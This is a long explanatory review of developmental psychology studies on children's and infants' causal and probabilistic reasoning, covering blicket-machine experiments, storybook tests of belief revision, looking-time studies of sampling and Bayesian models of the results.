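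Children's starting beliefs mattered less when the evidence was clear-cut. In another experiment, holding a block above the toy always worked and touching the toy with it never did. When given a new block, 19 of 24 children with an average age of nearly four held it above the toy. Bayes's rule predicts this, because if an action either always works or never does, one failure rules it out, however probable it seemed before. Children who averaged just over three were less consistent, and 10 of 17 held the block above the toy on their first attempt and 12 on their second.

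These children could have been copying the action that went with the music, so Kushnir and Gopnik also asked a group to make the toy stop, which none of them had seen anyone do. A block touching the toy had done nothing by itself, and a block hovering above it had set it off. With both blocks in place, eight of the fifteen children removed the hovering block, one removed the touching block, and six tried something else. When the touching block was the one that had set off the toy, eleven of fifteen removed it and none removed the hovering block.

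### Can being scared cause a tummy ache?

Preschoolers tend to deny that feelings can make people ill. In *Can Being Scared Cause Tummy Aches?* (2007), Schulz, Bonawitz and Griffiths used a storybook to give children evidence against this belief. Every morning for a week, Bunny feels scared about show-and-tell, eats a different food and gets a tummy ache. In the afternoons she eats other things and feels fine. On Sunday she is scared and eats a sandwich, and the experimenter asks whether being scared or eating the sandwich made her tummy ache. In a matching story, Bambi runs through the cattails every morning, runs somewhere else too, and gets itchy spots. Children have no particular reason to doubt that cattails cause itching.

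Some children heard only Sunday's page, and their answers give an estimate of their prior. The table shows how many children in each group of sixteen chose the cause that recurred every day. The two younger age groups share one Sunday-only group.

| Age | Cattails, Sunday only | Cattails, whole week | Fear, Sunday only | Fear, whole week |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 3 to 3½ | 8 | 10 | 2 | 4 |
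| 3½ to 4 | 8 | 15 | 2 | 2 |
| 4 to 5 | 8 | 16 | 2 | 8 |

The two stories have the same pattern of evidence, so a child who considered only which events occurred together would have treated fear and cattails alike. The oldest children shifted towards fear, from 2 in 16 to 8 in 16, but we would also expect eight if the story had confused them and they were guessing. Schulz and colleagues tested this by adding a second food to each morning in the story. Eleven of twenty children still chose fear, compared with about seven expected from guessing.

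The shift is in the right direction, and we can check its size against a Bayesian model built by Schulz and colleagues. In the model, each food has a 0.4 probability of being a cause of tummy aches, and fear has a 0.1 probability. A real cause always produces an ache, and aches almost never occur without one. If fear isn't a cause, then all seven foods eaten on the bad mornings must be, which has a probability of 0.4⁷, or about 0.0016. The week's evidence therefore changes the odds from 9 to 1 against fear being a cause to about 68 to 1 in favour. The sandwich might also be a cause, and the model divides the credit when both are, so it gives fear as the explanation with a probability of 0.79.

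The same calculation gives 0.80 for cattails. So by the end of the week, the prior barely affects the model's answers, whereas half of the oldest children blamed fear and all of them blamed cattails. The reported correlation of 0.85 between the model and the oldest children's answers hides this difference because it covers all the conditions together. Lowering the prior for fear to about 1 in 370 would bring the model down to the children's 50 per cent. But the model would then predict that fewer than 1 child in 100 would choose fear from Sunday's page alone, and 2 in 16 did. No single prior allows this model to explain how reluctant the children were to blame fear. They may have forgotten some of the days, or the story may have persuaded some of them completely and others not at all.

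Whatever the children learned was fairly specific. In another group, 36 per cent of children who had heard the story agreed that worrying could give someone a headache, compared with 31 per cent of those who hadn't. But when asked why Puppy, who was worried about starting school, had a sore stomach, 70 per cent of children who had heard the version with two foods gave a psychological reason, compared with 30 per cent of those who hadn't. Children who had blamed food in Bunny's story gave psychological reasons about as often as those who had blamed fear, so the forced choice may have failed to measure some of what they had learned.

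### Why younger children didn't change their minds

The results for children between three and a half and four are the most puzzling. Fifteen of sixteen picked out the cattails, so they could follow the pattern, but the pattern didn't change what they thought about fear. Their prior may have been too strong, or they may have been unable to follow evidence that conflicted with their beliefs.

Bonawitz, Fischer and Schulz, in *Teaching three-and-a-half-year-olds to revise their beliefs given ambiguous evidence*, tried to change each of these separately. They recruited eighty children with an average age of three years and nine months, all of whom had blamed food in a story like Bunny's. Over two weeks, an experimenter read each child five training books. One group practised finding the recurring cause in stories like Bambi's, none of which mentioned feelings. Another group heard about classrooms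 where eight of ten characters reacted the same way, to teach them how common bodily reactions to feelings are. A third heard simple explanations of how these reactions happen, such as how the brain makes an embarrassed person blush. The control group heard stories about feelings that had no bodily effects.

| Training | Blamed the feeling in a second story like Bunny's | Gave a psychological reason for Puppy's sore stomach |
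| --- | --- | --- |
| Finding the recurring cause | 35% | 50% |
| How common such reactions are | 45% | 40% |
| How such reactions happen | 45% | 55% |
| Control | 30% | 15% |

All three kinds of training seem to have helped on the Puppy question, though the result for the group that learned how common such reactions are was not statistically significant. The result for the children who practised finding causes is the most interesting, because their training taught them nothing about feelings. It should have helped only by making them better at using the evidence in the second story.

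But they did hardly better than the control group on that story, even though it was the closest to what they had practised. Bonawitz and colleagues consider the story an insensitive measure, because preschoolers often change their answer when someone asks them the same thing twice. This would explain why the control group rose from zero to 30 per cent, but I would still expect the practice to have an effect on that story first. The researchers also acknowledge that the training books may have taught the other two groups directly that feelings affect the body. The study is good evidence that these children's doubts about feelings can change, but weaker evidence that the children overcame them by weighing the story against a prior.

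### How a theory changes what is surprising

A child's beliefs also affect which evidence she looks for. In *The origins of inquiry*, Schulz defines evidence as surprising when it is less likely under the learner's favoured hypothesis than under a rival. Suppose a child favours one theory over another by 4 to 1, then sees something four times as likely under the other theory. Her odds are now even, so she is as uncertain as she can be and has good reason to investigate.

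Schulz describes an experiment from her work with Bonawitz and colleagues in which six- and seven-year-olds saw a lopsided block balancing on a support. Some believed that everything balances at its middle, while others correctly believed that the balance point depends on where the weight is. When the block balanced at its centre of mass, the children who expected it to balance at its middle chose to play with it, and the others preferred a new toy. When it balanced at its middle, the preferences reversed.

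All the children in each condition saw the same thing, but whether it surprised them depended on their theory. Two children with different priors may therefore go on to see different evidence, unlike the learners in the touching-and-hovering example, who see the same evidence throughout. Only a child who plays with the block instead of picking up the new toy can find out more about balance.

### Beliefs about what kinds of cause exist

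A theory of balance applies to every block, including ones the child has never seen. Psychologists use the philosopher Nelson Goodman's term "overhypothesis" for a belief about which kinds of hypothesis are likely to be true. Goodman imagined several bags of marbles. You draw three marbles from one bag and all are red, two from another and both are blue, and two from a third and both are green. You would probably conclude that each bag contains marbles of a single colour. If you then drew one purple marble from a new bag, you would expect the rest of that bag to be purple.

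Though only seven marbles were drawn, they are good evidence that marbles from the same bag tend to match in colour. If every bag held an even mixture of four colours, each later draw from a bag would match the first about one time in four, and all four later draws would match about one time in 256. A hierarchical Bayesian model applies Bayes's rule to both levels at once, so each marble changes what the learner believes about its bag and about bags in general.

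Preschoolers seem to use general rules like these to interpret what they see. In another experiment that Schulz describes, red blocks set off blue ones and blue blocks set off yellow ones, but red had no effect on yellow. A white block then set off a blue one, as a red block would. The experimenter put the white block behind a curtain, and a yellow block next to the curtain went off. Each child reached behind the curtain and took out the white block. Sixty-nine per cent then reached in again, apparently because they thought something else must have set off the yellow block. Only 6 per cent did so when the white block had earlier behaved like a blue one, which could have set off the yellow block by itself.

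### A machine that needs two blocks

In *When children are better (or at least more open-minded) learners than adults*, Lucas, Bridgers and colleagues compared how readily children and adults learn an unusual overhypothesis. Most people expect that any single blicket can set off a blicket machine (a one-block rule). The researchers also used a machine that needs two blickets at once (a two-block rule).

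In their main experiment, published in 2014, children of about four or five and university students first saw two rounds of training with three blocks, A, B and C. For one group, A and C each started the machine alone. For another, no single block started it, and the only pair that did was A and C. Everyone then saw three new blocks, D, E and F. D failed alone three times and E failed alone once. The machine then started with D and F together, with all three, and with D and F again. Under the one-block rule, where a single blicket is enough to start the machine, F is a blicket and D isn't. Under the two-block rule, where it takes two, D and F are both blickets, and E may or may not be one.

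After training on the two-block rule, 92 per cent of children called D a blicket, compared with 25 per cent of adults. After training on the one-block rule, the figures were 32 and 11 per cent. The adults might have understood the machine but been unwilling to call a block a "blicket" if it couldn't work alone, so the experimenter also asked both groups which blocks they would use to make the machine go. Twenty-one of the 25 children chose more than one, while 18 of the 28 adults chose only one. Adults did no better when the blocks became flowers that might make a toy bear sneeze. None of the 27 students tested classed the flower in D's role as the kind that causes sneezing.

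*Childhood as a solution to explore–exploit tensions* reports that children and adults both began by thinking the two-block rule less likely, but the evidence moved the children much further. Consistent with this starting belief, 42 per cent of children who had no training called D a blicket, which wasn't reliably different from the 32 per cent after one-block training.

Lucas and colleagues fitted a model in which the probability that the machine goes depends on n, the number of blickets on it:

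P(machine goes | n) = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−g(n − b)))

The value b is roughly how many blickets it takes to give the machine an even chance of turning on, and g is how sharply the probability rises around that number. Each overhypothesis is a belief about the values of b and g. The prior that best fitted the adults' answers had an average b of 0.2 and a variance of only 0.05, meaning near certainty that one blicket is enough. The children's had an average of 1.2 and a variance of 1.9, so it allowed for many kinds of machine. We would expect this if adults had stronger priors, but the researchers estimated the priors from the same answers they were trying to explain. Critics of Bayesian models object to this practice more generally.

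### From preschool to adulthood

If adults' priors come from experience, openness to the two-block rule should decline gradually with age. In *Changes in cognitive flexibility and hypothesis search across human life history*, Gopnik, O'Grady and colleagues (2017) gave the same task to children aged six to fourteen. After two-block training, 56 per cent of six- and seven-year-olds called D a blicket, as did 60 per cent of nine- to eleven-year-olds and 28 per cent of twelve- to fourteen-year-olds. The share fell in two steps, around the start of school and in adolescence. The first drop is less certain because the figure for preschoolers comes from the 2014 study.

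A social version produced a different pattern. People watched two dolls play on risky toys or refuse to, then explained the dolls' behaviour. Without evidence either way, twelve- to fourteen-year-olds rarely mentioned the situation. They scored 0.24 out of 2, while four-year-olds scored 0.93. But when the dolls' behaviour depended on the situation, the adolescents recognised this more often than six-year-olds or adults. Gopnik and colleagues conclude that flexibility can't depend only on how much someone has already learned.

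That may be right, but the low starting score isn't enough to show it, because people with the same first guess can differ in how easily they change their minds. Imagine two people who each expect the situation to explain a quarter of such cases. One bases this on the equivalent of 4 past cases and the other on 40. If both then see 4 new cases that the situation explains, the first person's estimate rises to 63 per cent and the second's to only 32 per cent.

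Lucas and colleagues suggest that children and adults may instead have the same priors but search differently. In simulated annealing, a technique from computer science, a program accepts improbable hypotheses readily at first and becomes stricter over time. A child who worked this way would treat all her hypotheses as closer in probability than they really are. The learner who began at 20 to 1 for touching gives hovering a probability of 0.29 after nine demonstrations and 0.96 after 27. If we flatten her beliefs by taking the square root of the odds, those probabilities become 0.39 and 0.83, so she looks more open-minded after nine demonstrations but is less certain after 27. A child with a weak prior would be nearly certain by then, so long runs of evidence could distinguish the two explanations, but the 2014 experiments were too short to do so.

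Children may also learn more because they try more things. *Development of Elective Flexibility and Related Cognitive Functions Across Three Cultures* describes a task by Emily Liquin and Gopnik in which settling for the obvious answer leads to a wrong conclusion. Preschoolers and young schoolchildren explored more than adults and were better at learning the truth. The article also notes that evidence on how flexibility develops is conflicting, partly because researchers have measured it so differently.

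The difference between children and adults on the blicket task doesn't seem limited to American students. Wente, MacDonald and colleagues (2017) tested 435 people, including low-income children and adults in Peru and low-income American preschoolers. Children in all the groups learned abstract causal rules, and the Peruvian children and adults mostly performed like their middle-class American counterparts.

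### Strong priors or the wrong model?

Gopnik's explanation, that adults have stronger priors, can't by itself account for what they did with the two-block machine. In training, A and C each failed to activate the machine alone, then activated it together. If blickets never fail, this result has zero likelihood under the one-block rule, so the rule's posterior is zero however strong its prior. Adults who kept to the one-block rule must have thought that blickets sometimes fail, or that the new blocks might follow a different rule from the old ones.

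Suppose an adult thinks that half of all blocks are blickets and that, under the one-block rule, a blicket works only half the time. The training and test events together are then about 54 times as likely under a reliable two-block rule as under the one-block rule. If she began with odds of 100 to 1 in favor of the one-block rule, she should still prefer it. Someone with the same prior who was sure that blickets never fail would have to reject it. How firmly an adult should hold to the one-block rule therefore depends on her model of how the data arise as well as on her prior. Gelman made a similar point in reply to Gopnik.

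The two explanations overlap in a hierarchical model. The one-block rule is a model of how blocks produce music, so it determines the likelihoods, but it is also a hypothesis with its own prior. The remaining disagreement is over whether the learner has considered the right possibility at all. Enough evidence will persuade her of the two-block rule if she gives it even a small probability, but no amount of evidence will if the rule has never occurred to her.

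For this machine, the evidence mostly supports Gopnik. In the first of the 2014 experiments, adults accepted D 24 per cent of the time after two-block training and 7 per cent after one-block training, a reliable difference. At least some of them could consider the two-block rule and moved towards it. Gelman had already conceded that Gopnik might be right about the machine.

Gelman's broader objection concerned a different example. Gopnik had asked whether Barack Obama's polls improved in September 2012 because of the Democratic convention, a mistake by Mitt Romney, or manipulation by pollsters. Gelman replied that all three could have contributed to some degree, so the question is how large each effect was. Suppose the convention added three points and the mistake added one. Someone who looks for a single cause will pick the convention, credit it with all four points, and then expect too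 much from the next convention. This error doesn't come from her prior, since she picked the larger cause.

Blicket machine experiments can't reveal this kind of error, because each block either is a blicket or isn't. The story about Bunny's tummy ache could have revealed it, since fear and the sandwich might both have contributed, but the experimenter made the children choose between them. A child who thought fear was slightly more to blame would have given the same answer as one who thought it was the only cause. A better test would ask how much each had contributed, then add more days to the story. A child with a strong prior against fear should gradually accept that it contributed, while one who assumed there was only one cause should become increasingly certain of a single cause, even if there were two.

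## What do babies notice about chance?

Babies have had little time to form beliefs about machines or tummy aches, so their expectations might show what people can do with probability before experience has taught them much. They can't answer questions, though, so most of the evidence comes from timing how long they look at things.

### Looking longer at the unexpected

The looking-time method assumes that babies look longer at events they didn't expect. Kunin, Piccolo and colleagues (2024), in *Perceptual and conceptual novelty independently guide infant looking behaviour*, illustrate it with a test of whether babies know that unsupported objects fall. A baby watches a ball roll along a platform repeatedly, for a fixed number of trials or until she gets bored. Then the ball follows a new path. In one version the platform supports it all the way, and in the other it rolls past the end and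 stays in mid-air. A trial usually ends once she has looked away for two seconds. Both events look new, so looking longer at the floating ball suggests that she expected it to fall.

Babies also look longer at things for other reasons, including colour, movement and sometimes familiarity. To attribute longer looking to surprise, an experimenter needs a control condition in which babies see the same things but have no reason to be surprised.

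### Five balls from a box

In the experiment mentioned earlier, which Fei Xu and Vashti Garcia published in 2008, eight-month-olds watched an experimenter take five ping-pong balls from a covered box. On some trials she took out four red balls and one white, and on others four white and one red. She then uncovered the box, which held mostly red balls. The babies looked longer when the sample was mostly white.

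That sample of four white balls and one red was very improbable. *Infants Distinguish Between Two Events Based on Their Relative Likelihood* (Kayhan, Gredebäck and Lindskog) gives 70 red balls and 5 white as an example of what the box held. Five balls drawn at random from that box would include four white and one red about once in 49,000 tries, and four red and one white 27 per cent of the time. *The emergence of probabilistic reasoning in very young infants* (Denison, Reed and Xu, 2012) gives the ratio in the box as 9 to 1, which would raise the chance of the mostly white sample to about 1 in 2,200. With either ratio, a baby with only a rough idea of the proportions could find that sample surprising.

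A baby might also look longer just because white balls next to a red box make a striking contrast. Xu and Garcia tested this by having the experimenter take the balls from her pocket. The babies saw the same samples and box, but now the box gave them no reason to expect any particular sample. They looked at the two samples for about the same time.

This is good evidence that the babies were sensitive to a likelihood, but it doesn't show that they used a prior. They had earlier seen both a mostly red box and a mostly white one, so they could have guessed from the sample which box was under the cover. If the two kinds of box were equally common, drawing four white balls and one red would make the mostly white box about 13,000 times as probable as the other. If mostly red boxes were a hundred times as common, the mostly white box would still be about 130 times as probable. So a baby who ignored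 how common each box was would have been surprised by the same outcome as one who took it into account.

Adults who watched the display rated the mostly white sample as unexpected, but they didn't mention probability when explaining why. So even people who can reason explicitly about chance don't seem to need to do so to find the sample unexpected.

Xu and Garcia also tried the task with six-month-olds, who looked longer at the mismatched sample even when it came from the pocket. The babies may have been responding only to the contrast between the sample and the box, or to both the contrast and the probability. Denison and colleagues removed the difference in contrast by keeping two boxes on the stage, one with 60 pink balls and 15 yellow and the other with the reverse. Together the boxes held equal numbers of each colour, whichever sample the experimenter drew. Sixteen six-month-olds looked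 at the improbable sample for 8.6 seconds on average and at the probable one for 6.0. Sixteen babies of four and a half months showed no reliable difference. They had spent more time looking at the other box during the sampling, so some of them may have missed where the balls came from.

### One object out of four

A single draw usually can't be as improbable as a sample of five balls can. *Intuitions of probabilities shape expectations about the future at 12 months* (Téglás, Girotto and colleagues, 2007) reports an experiment in which twenty one-year-olds watched films of four objects, three identical and one different, bouncing around a container with an opening at the bottom. After 13 seconds a screen hid the container and one object came out. If each was equally likely to leave, the different one had a 1 in 4 chance. The babies looked for 12.6 seconds when it came out and 9.3 seconds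 when one of the identical three did.

Before the test, the babies had seen objects leave this container only in two introductory films with two objects of each kind, so they couldn't have learned from experience that the odd object rarely came out. But they might have looked at it longer because it was different from the others. In a second experiment, a bar kept the three identical objects away from the opening, so only the odd one could leave. Twenty other babies looked longer when one of the three identical objects came out (14.3 seconds) than when the odd one did (12.1 seconds).

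A preference for odd objects can't explain both results. However, the first experiment excluded as many babies as it kept, mostly because they were fussy, and the second excluded twelve. The design also can't show whether a baby expected one of the three with a probability of 3/4 or merely expected an object from the larger group.

In 2011, Téglás, Edward Vul, Joshua Tenenbaum and others addressed the question of amounts by varying where the objects were when the screen came down and how long it stayed there. If the odd object is right beside the opening when it disappears, and something comes out almost at once, it will probably be that object, even though it's outnumbered. If the objects bounce unseen for longer, their last known positions matter less and the number of each kind matters more.

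The model estimates how likely each object is to leave first by simulating many ways the objects might continue to move. After a very short delay, the odd object might leave first in 95 of 100 simulations. After a long delay, it would leave first in about 25. The model predicts that babies will look longer at outcomes that occur in fewer simulations. One-year-olds' looking times were consistent with these predictions, depending on the objects' positions after the shortest delay and on the number of each kind after the longest.

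This is a stronger test than the 2007 experiment because a rule such as "expect the larger group" would fail when the delay was short. The model includes priors that objects continue to exist out of sight and move along continuous paths, but the researchers built these in and didn't change what the babies believed about how objects move. The results show that babies' expectations varied with several sources of information at once, but not how babies would revise a mistaken belief about objects.

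### Pressing a button and giving an answer

The 2007 paper also includes tests of older children, whose results depended on how they were asked. A ball bounced around a box with one hole on one side and three on the other, and children pressed a button when they saw it come out. If they expected it on the three-hole side, they should have reacted faster when it appeared there. Three-year-olds took 1.19 seconds for the three-hole side and 1.33 for the other. Five-year-olds took 0.78 and 0.84 seconds.

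The experimenter told other children that a special ball usually left through the single hole, and these children reacted faster on that side. The display was the same, so they were using what they had been told. But the experimenter had given them the answer, so they had nothing to weigh it against.

When asked before the test where the ball would come out, 31 of 49 five-year-olds chose the three-hole side, while three-year-olds showed no preference. So the three-year-olds showed an expectation in their reactions but not in their answers. For some children, 18 of the 24 balls then came out of the single hole. By the end, five-year-olds had adjusted to these frequencies and reacted faster on the single-hole side, yet 15 of 23 said that the ball had come out more often on the other side. That question, however, tests memory rather than prediction.

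### Which toys squeak?

So far the babies have known what was in the box and judged a sample from it. A learner usually has only the sample and wants to know about everything else. The answer can depend on how someone chose the sample. If a parent takes three blue toys from a box of mostly yellow ones and all three squeak, the parent may have been looking for toys that squeak, which suggests that the yellow ones don't.

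In *Infants consider both the sample and the sampling process in inductive generalization*, Gweon, Tenenbaum and Schulz (2010) tested babies who were 15 months old on average. An experimenter took blue balls from a box of blue and yellow balls and squeezed them to make them squeak. She then gave the baby a yellow ball, which didn't squeak, and counted how often the baby squeezed it.

The model compares two hypotheses, that all the balls squeak and that only the blue ones do. Let β be the share of blue balls in the box and n the number drawn. Let α be the baby's prior probability that the experimenter was choosing only from balls that squeak, as opposed to drawing at random. If all the balls squeak, both methods draw from the whole box, so the probability of getting n blue balls is βⁿ. If only blue ones squeak, deliberate choice always gives blue balls and a random draw gives them with probability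 βⁿ. The likelihood ratio in favour of all the balls squeaking is therefore:

L = βⁿ ÷ (α + (1 − α)βⁿ)

Gweon and colleagues set α to 1/2, except in the last two conditions below, where the experimenter's behaviour showed how she was choosing.

| What the babies saw | L | Squeezed the yellow ball | Average squeezes |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Three blue from a mostly blue box | 0.59 | 80% | 2.53 |
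| Three blue from a mostly yellow box | 0.03 | 33% | 0.87 |
| The same, with other babies | 0.03 | 38% | 0.75 |
| Two blue from a mostly yellow box | 0.12 | 47% | 1.35 |
| One blue from a mostly yellow box | 0.40 | 82% | 2.12 |
| The same, but squeezed six times | 0.40 | 82% | 2.41 |
| Three blue shaken out of a mostly yellow box | 1.00 | 76% | 3.53 |
| Three blue chosen deliberately from a mostly blue box | 0.42 | 73% | 2.13 |

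The number of squeezes correlated with L at 0.97. But babies who saw one blue ball squeezed six times were just as willing to try the yellow one as those who saw fewer squeezes, so the babies who saw three balls probably didn't hold back simply because they had seen more squeezing.

The share of babies who squeezed follows the model less closely. It stays between 73 and 82 per cent while L ranges from 0.40 to 1.00, and falls only when L is much lower. If babies began with even odds that the yellow balls squeaked, an L of 0.40 would lower the probability of a squeak to 29 per cent, but 82 per cent of them squeezed. A baby loses nothing by squeezing a ball, so it isn't a mistake to try one that probably won't squeak. Whether she squeezes is therefore a poor measure of how probable she thinks a squeak is.

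Unlike the tests of surprise, this inference requires a prior about how the experimenter chose the balls. The results rule out babies always assuming a random draw, because the number of balls and the contents of the box would then make no difference, but they don't otherwise determine the prior. A model in which babies assume deliberate choice from the start has a correlation of 0.92, which is too close to the other model's 0.97 to distinguish the two with only eight conditions.

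The comparison with the shaken box comes closest to changing that prior while holding the sample fixed. Three blue balls came out of the same mostly yellow box, but this time by accident, and the share of babies who squeezed the yellow ball rose from about a third to three quarters. However, the experimenter also shook the yellow ball out of the box like the blue ones, whereas before she had handed it over. Babies might have expected balls that arrived in the same way to behave in the same way. In another condition, she chose the blue balls deliberately and then shook out the yellow one, but she did this only with the mostly blue box, where the model predicts plenty of squeezing anyway.

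### What does the squirrel like?

Someone's choices can also reveal what she wants. Kushnir, Xu and Wellman (2010), in *Young Children Use Statistical Sampling to Infer the Preferences of Other People*, tested this with preschoolers and 20-month-olds. In the preschool version, a squirrel puppet took five toys of one kind, such as red discs, from a box. That kind made up all, half or 18 per cent of the toys in the box. The experimenter then offered the child one toy of that kind and two other toys, and asked for the one Squirrel liked. Each child did this twice, with different toys.

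Suppose a squirrel that likes red discs always takes them, and one with no preference takes toys at random. The table shows how probable a preference is after the squirrel takes five red discs, for two different priors. The last column gives the results reported in *The Child as Econometrician* (Lucas, Griffiths and colleagues, 2014).

| Share of red discs | Chance of five red at random | Preference, from a prior of 1 in 10 | Preference, from a prior of 1 in 2 | Times children chose the disc, out of 2 |
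| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 100% | 1 | 10% | 50% | 0.96 |
| 50% | 1 in 32 | 78% | 97% | 1.29 |
| 18% | about 1 in 5,300 | over 99% | over 99% | 1.67 |

The puppet took the same five toys every time, so children who only counted them would have answered the same way in every condition. The experiment therefore tests whether children use the likelihood to infer something they can't see. The prior matters more when the evidence is weaker, as with the half-and-half box, but the researchers didn't vary how common preferences were among squirrels. Children would have given the right answer for the 18 per cent box whether they expected most squirrels to be picky or only a few.

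Toddlers passed a similar test, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *Preschoolers Use Statistics to Understand Others*. An adult took five toys of one kind from a box and played with them happily. That kind made up either 18 or 82 per cent of the box. The toddlers inferred a preference for that kind only when it was scarce. The adult showed the same pleasure in both cases, so they must have been using the proportions in the box.

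### When total looking time shows no effect

Looking-time experiments with single draws have been less consistent. Téglás, Ibanez-Lillo and colleagues (2015), in *Numerical representations and intuitions of probabilities at 12 months*, found that one-year-olds looked longer at the unlikely outcome when the container held three objects of one kind and one of another, but not when it held twelve of one kind and four of another. Both ratios are 3 to 1, so the difficulty seems to come from the number of objects. Yet babies of about the same age can cope with much larger collections when the task is to crawl towards the cup more likely to hold a treat.

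Yeung, Denison and Johnson (2016), in *Infants' Looking to Surprising Events*, sought an explanation in how researchers measure looking. They showed videos to 19 babies aged 8 to 11 months while an eye tracker recorded where they looked. Three boxes each held 36 balls. For a baby who saw red balls drawn, the balls were all red in one box, half red in another and not red at all in the third. A woman drew a red ball from one of the boxes, put it in a small clear container next to that box and hid behind a curtain. By then she had covered the boxes again, so the babies had to remember what was in them.

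The babies looked at the scene for almost the same total time whichever box the ball came from (p = 0.99). An experimenter who timed the babies by watching them also found no reliable difference, though she recorded an average of 9.8 seconds of looking per trial and the eye tracker recorded only 4.2. This failure is surprising because it is impossible, not just improbable, for a red ball to come out of a box with no red balls.

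However, after the impossible draw, the babies looked more at the box the ball came from and the ball beside it than at the other boxes. This difference was less reliable after a draw from the mixed box, and there was no reliable difference after a draw from the all-red box. Yeung and colleagues suggest that the babies noticed something odd and searched for its cause, but were not surprised enough to look longer at the whole scene.

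That is plausible, and the researchers had predicted extra attention to the box, but the statistics support it less firmly than they seem to. The main analysis found that the box the babies looked at depended on which one the woman had used (p < 0.001). This would happen if babies looked at whichever box she had just handled, however probable the outcome. They had already done that before any ball was drawn, and the effect was even stronger then. To show that surprise mattered, the researchers needed to compare the extra looking at the chosen box across the three kinds of draw. Instead, they tested each kind separately and found a significant difference for two but not the third. Effects of similar size can give both significant and non-significant results, especially with 19 babies.

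The study also had no equivalent of Xu and Garcia's pocket test. A baby might remember that a box held yellow balls and look at it because a red one was now beside it, without thinking about where the red ball had come from. A finer measure can reveal an effect that total looking time hides, since a baby can look longer at one box and less at the curtain by the same amount. But it also gives researchers more places and periods to compare, and so more chances to find a difference by accident. The result is weak evidence on its own that these babies understood chance, but it is a good reason to run a larger study with that comparison planned in advance.

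Kayhan and colleagues used a finer measure in a larger study of 75 babies aged 6, 12 and 18 months. An animated machine dropped two samples from the same box at once, and an eye tracker recorded how the babies divided their attention between them. The more likely sample was 9, 25, 81 or 625 times as probable as the other. Babies' preference for the less likely sample grew with this ratio when the samples had six balls, but the ratio had no effect when they had eight.

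The pattern with six balls doesn't entirely fit the method's basic assumption. At the two lower ratios, 18-month-olds looked longer at the likely sample. The researchers suggest that babies turn to what is familiar when a comparison gets hard. They may be right, but if longer looking can mean either surprise or familiarity, experimenters have to say in advance which they expect. The mix of colours in the samples also differed between the higher and lower ratios. At the two higher ratios, each sample had five balls of one colour and one of the other, and at the two lower ones, four and two. A single odd ball may attract attention regardless of its probability. Comparing the ratios of 625 and 81 avoids this problem, because they used the same mixes of balls with different boxes, and the difference between them wasn't significant.

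### How reliable is the method?

Kunin and colleagues combined 76 experiments on what babies aged 3 to 12 months expect of objects and people. The 1,899 babies looked about 2.1 seconds longer at unexpected events than at expected ones, a difference of 0.29 standard deviations. Tests for publication bias gave mixed results, and correcting for it reduced the effect to between 0.17 and 0.23. Babies who had grown more bored with the first display looked longer at something visually new, but not at something unexpected. This makes it less likely that the whole literature measures a response to how things look.

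These experiments tested physical and social events rather than draws from a box, but their effect size is a useful guide. If a baby's two looking times have a correlation of about 0.5, a study would need roughly 95 babies for an 80 per cent chance of detecting a difference of 0.29 standard deviations. With 19 babies, the chance is less than one in four. So the lack of an effect on total looking time in Yeung and colleagues' study is only weak evidence that babies don't notice improbable events. The successful experiments with 16 or 20 babies probably overestimate how much longer babies look, because a difference usually has to be large to be statistically significant in a small study.

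More recent work has found the effect with single draws from large boxes. In *Expecting the Unexpected* (2024), an experimenter covered her eyes, took a ball from a box of red and white balls, and looked at it before showing it to the baby. When she didn't seem surprised, babies looked longer at an improbable colour than at a probable one, as in the earlier studies. When she did, that preference disappeared or reversed. Her surprise suggested that she had drawn the less likely colour, so this design comes closer than most to making babies combine an expectation with evidence against it.

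## Why do three- and four-year-olds fail at choices that babies seem to pass?

By the age of three, a child can say which colour she expects and pick the container she wants a prize from. Her answers should be easier to interpret than a baby's looking times, from which experimenters have to infer what the baby expects. In several experiments, though, her answers are no better than guesses.

### From asking to choosing

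The oldest evidence against preschoolers' understanding of chance comes from Jean Piaget and Bärbel Inhelder, who published a book on children's ideas of chance in 1951. They asked children, for instance, which colour an experimenter was most likely to draw at random from a mixed collection. Gualtieri and Denison (2019), in *A comprehensive examination of preschoolers’ probabilistic reasoning abilities*, report that an answer counted as correct only if the child referred explicitly to probability. According to Boyer's (2005) summary in *The Sensitivity of Five- to Ten-Year-Old Children to Value, Probability, and Loss*, children of about five couldn't tell certain events from random ones. Those between eight and ten started well and then made mistakes, and children didn't show that they understood chance until they were ten to twelve.

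Piaget's method is demanding because a child might expect the right colour but be unable to say why. In *Nonverbal Probability Judgments by Young Children*, Yost, Siegel and Andrews (1962) compared it with a method in which children chose between containers, and found that young children could act in line with probabilities under the right conditions.

However, choosing may be too easy a test of whether children understand probability. In *Children's Understanding of Probability Concepts*, Hoemann and Ross (1971) showed children two circles divided into black and white. Children did equally well at comparing the proportions of a colour and at saying which circle was more likely to stop on that colour if spun. With only one circle, they made more mistakes about probability than about proportion. Hoemann and Ross concluded that comparing two circles doesn't require a concept of probability,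 since the child only has to see which one is blacker. The same is true of comparing two boxes of balls. But proportion is the right basis for choosing when someone draws blindly from a well-mixed box, so a child who can't use it at all has a more basic problem than lacking a concept of probability.

### Lollipops and eggs

Stephanie Denison and Fei Xu adapted the choice between containers for one-year-olds in a 2010 paper, and ran further experiments with it in *The origins of probabilistic inference in human infants* (2014). In the later experiments, the experimenter first put a pink and a black lollipop on the floor and noted which one the baby crawled to. She then showed the baby two clear jars with different mixtures of pink and black lollipops. She covered the jars, closed her eyes and took one lollipop from each, with only the stick showing above her fist. She put each lollipop in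 an opaque cup beside the jar it came from. The baby then crawled to one of the cups.

In one version, one jar held 16 preferred lollipops and 4 of the other kind, and a second jar held 24 preferred and 96 of the other kind. The chance of drawing a preferred lollipop was 80 per cent from the first jar and 20 per cent from the second, although the second held more preferred lollipops. A baby who went by the number of preferred lollipops would choose the wrong cup. More babies than chance would predict chose the right one.

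This separates proportion from one kind of number, but not from other cues. A baby would also succeed by avoiding the jar with more unwanted lollipops, or by noticing only that one jar was mostly pink and the other mostly black. *Do infants compare ratios or use simpler heuristics in probabilistic inference?* tested the second possibility with pairs of jars that had the same majority. Infants preferred a jar with a 4 to 1 ratio of desirable objects (80 per cent) to one with 1.5 to 1 (60 per cent), which they couldn't have done by noting the majority in each. But they chose at random when the ratios were reversed, with 20 per cent desirable objects in one jar and 40 per cent in the other. The gap was 20 percentage points in both cases, so whatever the infants were comparing, it worked better when most of the objects were ones they wanted.

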